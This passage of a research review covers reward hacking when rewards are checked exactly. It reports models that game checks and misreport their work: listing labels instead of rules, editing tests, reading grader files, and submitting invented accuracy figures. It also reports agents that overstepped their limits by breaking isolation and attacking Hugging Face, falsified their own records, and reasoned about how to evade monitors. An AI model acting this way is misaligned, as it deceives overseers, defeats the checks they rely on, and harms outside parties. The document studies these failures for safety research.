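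The claim in the paper's title is mainly about price. Gemma 4 26B cost about $0.45 per 1,000 graded tasks, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6 in the researchers' evaluation setup. On average, policies trained with Gemma came within one percentage point of the best policy in each comparison. Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing these results, and they never trained a policy with any of the three evaluation models as the judge. A simpler rule, choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy, came within 2.7 points of the best policy on average. On the full HealthBench set, it fell 6.2 points short and captured only 46% of the available improvement. Their evaluation used the same rubrics as training, so it could not detect the kind of rubric failure that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

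The same warning applies to judges that compare a response with a reference answer. Wang reports that *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues) found that policies could still exploit the more accurate judges of mathematical answers, especially those fine-tuned for the task. Wang also cites *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which shows that very short strings containing no solution can fool judges. Such strings are unlikely to appear in a fixed set of ordinary responses, so a judge can score well on that set and still accept them.

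## Which forms of Goodhart's law remain when the check is exact

Judge models go wrong partly because they misjudge the property they are meant to test. If a checker never misjudges that property, and the property is all the developer wants, the proxy reward equals the gold score however much the model is trained. But developers usually want more than they can test, such as a sound argument as well as a right answer. The regressional variant of Goodhart's law, selection on noise, is then limited to selection on luck, while the other three variants remain in altered forms.

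### Luck instead of noise

A reward model's score contains random error, so choosing the highest-scoring response partly selects for errors that raised the score. An exact checker adds no error, but a response can still be correct by chance. Suppose a policy can solve 20% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses at random on the rest. It gets 20% right by reasoning and another 20% by guessing, so half the answers the checker accepts are guesses, and GRPO reinforces them just as it does the others.

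If the policy can work out 80% of the questions, guesses make up only about 6% of the accepted answers. When the answer is an arbitrary number, a blind guess almost never matches.

### Lists instead of rules

Unlike a reward model, an exact checker correctly judges whether any response has the tested property, however strange the response is. But the tested property can still stop matching the goal when training produces unfamiliar kinds of response. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) recorded this happening during training.

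One set of puzzles describes trains and the cars they pull, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that explains the labels. For example, suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The rule "a train is eastbound if it has a red car" gives both trains the right label. So does a list stating that train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound. A checker that tests only the labels accepts both answers, because it correctly finds that each one reproduces the labels.

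Helff and colleagues separate the two with a second check on a renamed puzzle:

1. The model answers the original puzzle once.
2. A program copies the puzzle and renames every train and car. For example, train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1. Colours and other attributes stay the same.
3. The program applies the model's answer, unchanged, to both versions.
4. An answer that gets every label right in the original but not in the copy counts as a shortcut.

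The renaming changes only the names, which a rule should not depend on. The red-car rule still works, because c1 is red and t1 is therefore eastbound. The list fails because it identifies trains by name and has no entry for t1.

Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for about 500 steps. One copy earned its reward from the label check and the other from the renaming check, and nothing else differed. In the run rewarded by the label check, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. The label score then kept rising while the renaming score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart, with a maximum reward of 10. In the run rewarded by the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

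This is extremal Goodhart with an exact checker. Early in training, passing the label check correlated with finding a rule, but this stopped once the model began listing labels instead. The gold score stalled but didn't fall, perhaps because the model mainly lists labels on hard puzzles it would otherwise have failed. The evidence is one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but comparing them isolates the reward as the cause.

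Tests of released models fit this explanation. Across all the models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts in the ten easier difficulty levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5 nano listed labels on 368 of 1,000 puzzles and GPT-5 on 4. GPT-5 mini did so on none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Models without RLVR, such as GPT-4o, never did.

Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with RLVR produce these shortcuts, though they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. RLVR isn't sufficient to cause the shortcuts, because two of the three OLMo models trained with it produced none. The third, OLMo 3.1, produced 13 shortcuts and had a longer period of reinforcement learning than its predecessor of the same size.

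The renaming check also misses some answers that only list the trains. Suppose an answer describes each eastbound train separately by its colours and number of cars, and no westbound train fits any of the descriptions. It uses no names, so it passes both checks, but it still lists the eastbound trains one by one. The near-zero gap in the second run can't rule out such answers, because both scores would accept them.

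### What a proof certifies

Formal proof is where Goodhart's law seems least likely to apply, because the Lean kernel checks every step of a proof and persuasive wording can't affect the result. But Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't certify that the statement correctly translates the original problem.

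Small details of the formal language can change a statement's meaning. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. The natural numbers also include zero, so a statement meant for positive integers covers an extra case unless the translator excludes it.

An early version of one problem in the CombiBench benchmark had hypotheses that no object could satisfy. Lean could easily refute them, so any conclusion followed and the proof was trivial. Other faults make a problem impossible to prove. One problem in ProverBench asks for a proof that the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ.

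Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 warnings. A machine could confirm the fault behind 398 of these, for example by finding a counterexample. The counts aren't error rates, because several variants contain the same problems and many warnings concern only possible faults.

Automatic checks also miss most unfaithful translations. In *ProofPatch* (2026), the strictest automatic tests flagged 47 formal statements and were wrong about only two, but they found 5 to 8% of the unfaithful ones. Most of the ones they missed were true and consistent but expressed a different problem, which a reviewer can detect only by reading the original.

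More can go wrong when a model writes the formal statement as well as the proof. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 statements that were meant to capture informal mathematics problems and that Lean had accepted as proved. An automatic check classed 73.6% as correct and non-trivial, but only about 43% were faithful to the problem, an estimate extrapolated from 45 cases that one person reviewed. For a problem whose answer was 129, one statement was only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129.

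A training experiment shows that a policy will exploit weak statements, which these audits don't show. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets its specification. The share of programs that passed rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan then found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions.

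Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so the verifier correctly accepts it. Most programmers would never submit such a program, so the weak specification would seem adequate in ordinary use.

Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their work after feedback from the verifier. In this setup, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This increase shows that useful training was still possible after the changes. Its difference from the original increase doesn't measure how much of the original gain was hacking, because the tasks and procedures also changed.

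### Right answers by another route

Causal Goodhart occurs when training optimizes something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Sound reasoning tends to produce right answers, but rewarding right answers doesn't guarantee sound reasoning if the policy can reach them another way.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) documents models guessing an answer to difficult science questions and confirming that it fits without deriving it. The paper conjectures that this happens because guessing and checking always beats giving up when the reward depends only on the final answer, and because that reward is the same whether the model derived the answer or searched for it. This explanation is plausible, but the paper reports no training experiment to test it.

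*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports that on two sets of reasoning problems with loopholes, accuracy rose sharply in training but stagnated or fluctuated on test problems. Its examples of loopholes include prompts that leak the answer and multiple-choice questions that the model can answer by guessing.

If a model guesses an answer and then confirms it, an engineer who needs only the number may not mind, but someone who wants to publish the derivation would.

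### Claims that carry no certificate

Some tasks allow an exact check of one answer but not of its opposite. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to say whether a Python function is correct. A model that answers "buggy" must supply an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure by comparing the function's output with a reference. No finite set of tests can generally confirm the answer "correct". The reward is therefore r for a counterexample that works, zero for one that fails, and b for answering "correct". Because the answer "correct" is not checked, a model always receives b for it, even when the function is buggy.

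Let p be the probability that a counterexample works. If k of the n responses to a buggy program are bluffs, the expected advantage of a bluff is

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr)$$

Bottman and Oblomkov used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Let b be the reward for a bluff, r the reward for a working counterexample, and p the probability that an honest attempt produces one. Training favours honest attempts when their expected reward, pr, exceeds b, and favours bluffing when it is less than b. One of their code models started with p = 0.735, so if the reward for a bluff is 1, the reward for a working counterexample has to be more than 1.36 for training to favour honest attempts.

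Tests of this threshold covered seven conditions across code, a small logic language called Datalog, and grade-school mathematics with the option of answering "I don't know". No run that started with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, defined as giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time when a bluff was available.

Some runs that started slightly below the threshold also recovered, because training with the checker raised p. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random, at the starting model's success rate. At pr/b = 0.95 on Datalog, honesty fell and then recovered to 68–85% in all four runs with the checker, but collapsed in all four with the lottery. With the checker, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised pr/b above 1 before honest attempts disappeared.

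Correct programs complicate the picture. For them "correct" is the right answer, and rewarding it also makes the model more likely to say it about buggy programs. The condition for honesty to increase at a given step becomes

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

where κ is the strength of this pull and p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. The pull weakens as the model settles its answers on correct programs. Runs just above the original threshold therefore become less honest at first and then recover. The gold score falls and then rises, the reverse of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured, so anyone who extrapolated from the early steps would be too pessimistic.

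Increasing the reward for counterexamples helps only up to a point. At pr/b = 3, two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct at the end of training, down from 80% and 74% before it.

Training had changed what the collapsed models reported, but they could still tell the cases apart. In ten collapsed Datalog models, a simple classifier using their activations still ranked true claims above false ones 92–99% of the time. The change in reporting is a simple case of causal Goodhart, because rewarding the claim that a program is correct makes the claim more common without making any program more correct.

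### Going around an exact check

An exact check reduces adversarial Goodhart because flattery and confident wording no longer raise the reward. A policy can still gain reward by altering the grader, or when the surrounding software reports a success that the exact check never confirmed.

That second failure has affected Lean. In versions before 4.20.0, a bug in the `apply?` command could make a proof appear to succeed when the kernel had not accepted a complete proof in the normal way. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs to this bug. They also warn about `native_decide`, a command that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, because known compiler bugs have made it possible to prove a contradiction. They predict that provers trained with reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises the reward. Three proofs from one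 model family are weak evidence for such a general claim, but they show that a model's proof can appear to succeed because of a bug in the checking software. Developers can reduce this risk by using patched versions and restricting which commands and axioms are allowed.

Helff and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes disguised a list as a rule, which looks more like deception. One example was "a train is eastbound if it has car0_1, or ..., or car10_1". They suggest that optimization may encourage models to conceal their shortcuts. However, the label check would reward a disguised list and an open one equally, so it gives models no incentive to disguise the list. The instruction to write a rule may be enough to explain the disguise.

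### Hacking learned from correct rewards

In all the cases so far, some response earned a reward the developer would not have wanted to give. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested whether a model can learn to hack when no response earns such a reward. They gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems, each with several visible tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that test's input as a special case, which they counted as a hack.

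To build the training data, the researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and 28% of its programs were hacks. They then sampled ten responses per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks, which left 146 examples. Finally, they deleted the original instruction and fine-tuned the model on these examples. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the baseline. A model trained on honest examples with the instruction left in hacked less often.

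The reasoning in the examples may explain this. Half of the responses mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. In one response, the model considered a workaround for the wrong test, then wrote a program that returned the true minimum of three numbers. Training on that response reinforced considering a workaround as well as writing the honest program.

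Readers of the post raised several objections:

- The language model that identified hacks could have missed some. Azarbal and colleagues inspected much of the data by hand and removed two or three further hacks. They had also found the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.
- Discarding hacks could leave a set of problems on which hacking is unnatural, and talk of hacking might mean something different there. Sampling ten responses per problem reduces this bias, because most problems then yield an honest response.
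- The data and the test conditions still differ in one respect, since the researchers filtered out hacks in training but not in the evaluation.
- Nobody trained a model on the programs alone, without the reasoning. If hacking still increased, the reasoning couldn't be the whole explanation.

The effect also depends on the starting model. The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already hacked often. Even so, every model hacked more after training without the instruction than with it. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, generated responses under stricter instructions than it used in training, the reverse of the earlier setup, and hacking fell. Both results suggest that instructions affect hacking separately from rewards.

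However, the experiment differs from RLVR because it used supervised fine-tuning on selected responses and because the unwanted reasoning came from an instruction that the researchers added on purpose. Azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why current frontier models hack. The labels were perfect for the final program but did not assess the reasoning that led to it, so this is another case where the check was right about one property and the developer also cared about another.

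### Misspecification or overoptimization

These tasks are badly specified, but they can still count as cases of overoptimization. Helff and colleagues' label check tested labels correctly, and Dafny correctly verified the specifications it received, so the fault was in how the tasks were specified. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) describes the general problem as a policy maximizing the reward it receives, which is not the one its developers want, and applies this description to learned reward models and monitors too. If misspecification ruled out overoptimization, the curves that Gao and colleagues measured wouldn't show overoptimization either.

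"Misspecification" and "overoptimization" are better kept as separate terms. A task is misspecified before training starts if the tested property differs from the goal, whereas overoptimization happens during training. The incomplete tests in Chuyifei Zhang's coding experiment and the label check were both misspecified, but only the label check led to overoptimization.

What developers call the problem affects which remedy they try. "Overoptimization" suggests the remedies for reward models, such as a larger proxy or more comparisons, but these work by reducing errors, and an exact checker has none. Developers who call it "misspecification" are more likely to change what the reward tests, as Helff and colleagues did with renaming and Tan did by removing weak specifications. On Datalog, where a program can certify either verdict, Bottman and Oblomkov's models stayed 90–99.5% honest when they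 were rewarded only for certified answers.

Developers can't always make the reward fully match the goal. Tests, for example, can't certify that a program is correct on every input, so a reward based on them will be imperfect however carefully the developer writes it. The developer then has to manage the effects of training on that reward, for instance by choosing how much reward to give each kind of answer. Calling the mismatch "misspecification" makes it sound like an avoidable mistake.

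The wording of the goal also changes the reported error rates. The label check accepts no errors if the goal is correct labels, but if the goal is a rule, every list it accepts is an error, which is how Gupta and Joshi classify them.

Azarbal and colleagues' result fits neither word, because the developer wanted every program that was rewarded. They note that if "reward hacking" means exploiting a misspecified training reward, hacking comes from imperfect labels by definition. They use the term more broadly, for behaviour that looks like something a flawed reward would favour. A developer who used the narrower definition could check every reward in their dataset, find nothing wrong, and still release a model that hacks more often than before.

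## Observations of frontier models

Developers of the largest models rarely publish both a proxy reward and a gold score from the same training run. Most of what outsiders know about how these models exploit verifiers comes from tests of finished models and, occasionally, investigations of incidents.

The first widely discussed reports date from 2025. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described models exploiting their graders during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Thaman (2026) reports in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found OpenAI's o3 hacking some of its test tasks, including tasks scored on a measured quantity such as running time.

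In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied hacking in production coding environments. As Thaman summarizes it, a model that learned to hack during reinforcement learning also misbehaved more broadly in some evaluations, for example by committing sabotage or pretending to share its developers' aims. Some mitigations reduced these effects. The study mainly examines the consequences of hacking, so it does not show how proxy and gold scores diverge during training.

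### Three estimates for one model

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

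METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes raises the estimate to over 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours).

Counting cheats as failures gives roughly a gold score, but it understates the model's ability if the model could also have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives roughly a proxy score, which overstates the model's ability if it couldn't have. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming either, but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It believes, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, that the model's software and research abilities are not far beyond those of other leading models.

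A few cheats on very long tasks can change the estimate greatly, so the wide range does not mean that most attempts involved cheating. METR says it detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but that the wording of tasks and prompts can also affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

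### Exploit rates in 13 models

Thaman compared 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on the same four families of tasks: processing data, analysing logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged files. Each family has six steps. The tasks all have honest solutions, but the agent can also take shortcuts, such as reading the grader's files, which sit beside the task's inputs. Thaman says this layout follows common practice in public benchmarks.

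A program that the agent cannot access recomputes the correct output, and a separate set of rules flags runs whose logs show signs of an exploit. Thaman checked 100 runs by hand and found exploits in 47 of the 50 flagged runs and in none of the 50 unflagged runs.

In one task, o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. An honest solution took about eight tool calls, but o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the submission checker, saw that the checker never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures. The submission passed the visible check but failed when the grader recomputed the results on hidden data.

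These are the results for two models from each developer:

| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Exploits on standard tasks (%) | Exploits on hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
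| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

Gupta and Joshi report rates from 0% to 22.3% across the 13 models, a range that combines the standard and hard tasks. The highest rate on the standard tasks alone is 13.9%.

The exploit rate differs from the proxy–gold gap. DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited the environment far more often than DeepSeek-V3 but also solved more tasks according to the hidden check. Like a copied bug fix, the answers o3 took from the precomputed file were correct, so that run counts as both a success and an exploit.

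The hard tasks contain the same shortcuts as the standard tasks but require more honest work. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard tasks, and all 13 models exploited the hard tasks more often. Exploits also became much more common when Thaman linked five steps into a chain. The agent can check the first four steps itself but not the fifth, because the grader uses hidden data or a limit that only the grader can measure.

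Wu and Tang's small models also returned to hacking when they could rarely solve the problems honestly, but training was reinforcing their hacks, whereas Thaman's models were not learning during the test. Difficulty may therefore increase hacking in two ways during training, since models try more exploits on hard tasks and GRPO reinforces each successful exploit more strongly when honest attempts fail.

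Thaman's best evidence about reinforcement learning comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining data. After pretraining, V3 learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero was trained directly with reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6% and R1-Zero's was 13.9%, and the difference appeared in all four task families. R1-Zero's training may have taught it to exploit tasks, or V3's may have suppressed an existing tendency to do so. Testing the pretrained model that both started from would help distinguish these explanations. Thaman calls the result an association and does not claim to have isolated the effect of reinforcement learning.

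Among the other developers' models, those that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning also have higher exploit rates. For Anthropic, this holds only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet is classed as more focused on reasoning than the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models compared also differ in ability and training data, so the pattern does not establish that reinforcement learning causes the higher rates.

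The smallest differences between models deserve little weight. Each model attempted ten instances of each task family, with six steps per instance, so a single exploit in those 60 steps would give a rate of 1.7%. Thaman reports a rate of 0.3% for one model on one family, which is hard to reconcile with the stated sample sizes. The large difference between the two DeepSeek models does not depend on such small figures.

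The exploit rates reflect the models' tendencies, but they also depend heavily on the opportunities the environment offers. When Thaman restricted access to files, protected the grader and checked each step, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed.

### Agents that studied the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must attack a piece of software and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, to prove it succeeded. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began to communicate, and many then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 of them joined the attack.

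Within hours, the agents could produce the right flag without completing the task. They did not consider this enough, because they had concluded from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers.

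The scorer OpenAI used did not check the agents' method. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents found a flag that would have passed but continued the attack for days without improving their scores.

In the training experiments with corrupted verifiers, the policy learned from rewards the verifier gave, whereas these agents acted on a mistaken prediction of how a verifier would score them. An agent that submitted its flag at once would have received the same proxy score as one that first attacked another company, so the score could not have shown how far the agents went. The agents' behavior is close to the deliberate manipulation that Gao and colleagues warned could invalidate their curves.

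The agents' expectations also led them to tamper with their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records they examined. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that reached its graders or monitors. The two reports may describe different records. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders.

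OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues stress the agents' interest in the scorer. Both could be right about different stages, since OpenAI also says that reasoning about the grader kept the agents going after they had the flag. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 long transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though they describe these AI analysts as often unreliable.

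Tasks without an honest solution again played a large role. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part.

### Cheating over a training run

OpenAI then used language models to search the reasoning, actions and outputs of past training runs for the origins of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to set the time shown on a social media post, but the interface offered no way to do so. The agent took control of its test machine to change the time and was rewarded for it.

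OpenAI reports that attempts to probe the surrounding system became more common over one of the runs that contributed to the model most responsible for the attack. This is the closest any of these reports comes to the curves measured on reward models. But OpenAI gives only the frequency of the behaviour over part of a run, with no gold score, so we can't tell whether true performance rose, stalled or fell as the probing increased.

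The increase is hard to generalize to other training runs, because OpenAI chose this run for what the resulting model later did and had adjusted its search to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. The category is also hard to define, because, as OpenAI notes, an unexpected shortcut is sometimes exactly what it wants an agent to find. Most of the cheating OpenAI found was much simpler than these two cases and consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history.

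Gupta and Joshi suspect that audits of fixed outputs understate how often a policy produces exploitable errors, but they say nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's records could help if the company reported how often each kind of exploit occurred across all its runs and how many earned a reward.

The cause of the model's later behaviour also remains uncertain. OpenAI says that rewards for complex cheating may have contributed, but testing this would require a comparable run without those rewards. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether it emerged suddenly. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

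### Whether newer models hack less

Several figures from 2026 suggest that some newer models hack less. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that have no honest solution. On coding problems, the hacking rate was 37.5% for Mythos Preview and 45.0% for Opus 4.6. On tasks done through a computer's graphical interface, the rates were 13.3% and 24.0%, respectively.

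OpenAI reports a much larger drop. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

These results do not show a general decline in reward hacking. Two months before the incident investigations appeared, METR found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any earlier public model it had tested the same way. In Thaman's tests, the exploit rate rose from 6.8% for OpenAI's o1 to 11.8% for the later o3. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fell to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, classed 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents as reward hacking.

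These percentages can't be combined into one trend because the tests give models different opportunities. When a task has no honest solution, a model can only hack, give up or fail. Thaman's tasks always have an honest solution, and a model has to find the shortcut itself. The *BAITBENCH* figure is high partly because every task was designed to contain a working shortcut.

Instructions can change hacking rates as much as a new model does. Telling Claude Mythos Preview not to hack reduced its hacking rate on impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20.0%. Opus 4.6, however, hacked more often on the graphical-interface tasks with such an instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). In *BAITBENCH*, a reminder about valid solutions lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted exploits that they had recognized as invalid. OpenAI found that its production software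 and instructions could reduce attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Rates measured without those safeguards may therefore poorly predict what customers see, but they may be closer to the rates in training, where such safeguards are often absent.

OpenAI's 0% result should be interpreted with particular care because the company designed the test around a known incident and, after that incident, expanded its training against the behaviour involved. A model could do well on the test and still misbehave in a less familiar situation. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify how the test relates to the model's training and to the incident. The revision also states that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Even if the test is representative, 0% is only an estimate of the true rate. A model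 that hacks in 3% of runs would have about a 5% chance of producing no hacks in 100 independent runs.

A low rate of observed misbehaviour can also mean that a model has become better at hiding it. METR found the visible cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since training might have taught that model to evade detection. METR had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI had told it about attempts to have another instance of the model conceal evidence. METR says ruling out such evasion would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation does not provide.

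## How overoptimization is detected when rewards are checkable

Developers can look for exploitation during training, while they can still change the reward. Moya and colleagues proved that developers can't identify which accepted responses are wrong from the verifier's verdicts alone. Detection methods therefore need other information, such as better tests, the text of the response or the model's internal activations.

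### A second, stricter check

The most direct method is to score a sample of responses with a stricter check that isn't used in the reward. For code this might be a larger test suite, and for Helff and colleagues' puzzles it was the renaming check. Running both checks on new problems as well as the training problems can help explain a low score on the new ones. The model may have learned things that don't carry over, which is an ordinary generalization gap, or it may have learned to exploit the verifier.

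In this made-up example, two runs start from the same model, and the table gives the percentage of responses that pass.

| Problems | Check | Before training | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Used for the reward | 40 | 85 | 85 |
| Training | Stricter | 36 | 80 | 45 |
| New | Used for the reward | 40 | 58 | 83 |
| New | Stricter | 36 | 53 | 43 |

The training reward rises equally in both runs, and it ends up above the strict score on new problems by 32 points in run A and 42 in run B. Moving to new problems accounts for 27 of those points in run A and 2 in run B, and changing the check accounts for the other 5 and 40. A developer who saw only the total gaps might think the runs had much the same problem. If the stricter check also rejects everything the first one rejects, the hacked share on new problems went from 10% to about 9% in run A and to 48% in run B.

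Growth in the gap between checks is stronger evidence of overoptimization than the gap's size. In Chuyifei Zhang's coding experiment, incomplete tests inflated the training reward by about eight points, but wrong solutions that passed the tests never became more common. An exploit can also widen the gap only on the training problems, as would happen if a policy memorized wrong reference answers.

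The stricter check's extra tests can reject correct programs, and it will miss any exploit that passes both checks. Developers can use selection error to identify a risky verifier before training, but calculating it also requires gold scores. For rubric tasks without a better check, developers may have to rely on indirect signals such as the self-internalization gap.

### Tasks that cannot be passed honestly

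*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes the tests contradict the instructions, so any solution that passes must violate the instructions, and no better check is needed. One task asks for a function that counts the integers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with k = 3, the answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test requires 3. Another version of the benchmark keeps the original test alongside the altered one, so the tests also contradict each other.

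A language model altered the tests. For tasks from SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues discarded any altered test that the project's own fix or an empty patch could pass. They told the models being evaluated to follow the instructions when the tests conflicted with them, and not to modify the tests.

GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a single altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short problems from LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark, it passed only 2.9% of those with a single altered test. Some models edited the tests. Others returned objects that compared equal to anything, or wrote functions that counted their own calls and changed their answer based on the count.

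The rate depends heavily on the prompt. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% and had no significant effect on the original benchmark. When models could stop and flag a faulty task, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%.

A developer could run a fixed set of impossible tasks at each checkpoint, with the same prompt and no reward. A rising pass rate would mean that the policy had become more likely to break its instructions to pass tests. It would not measure how often the policy hacks ordinary tasks. It would also miss ordinary bugs that incomplete tests fail to catch, because such bugs don't help the policy pass an impossible task.

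Impossible tasks are also useful for testing monitors, since any attempt that passes must have cheated. Language models monitoring the attempts caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

### Comparing several attempts

A monitor may detect reward hacks better if it sees several attempts together. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested this on 517 trajectories, which are records of an agent's steps and its exchanges with a user. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories, 268 with hacks and 249 without, and three software engineers reviewed them.

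The paper measures detection by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the hacked and benign classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 0.45 when it saw one trajectory at a time and 0.63 when it compared several. A coin toss would score about 0.5 on the full set, so even the better result is modest. The paper describes 0.63 as the share of hacks detected, but macro-F1 does not measure that.

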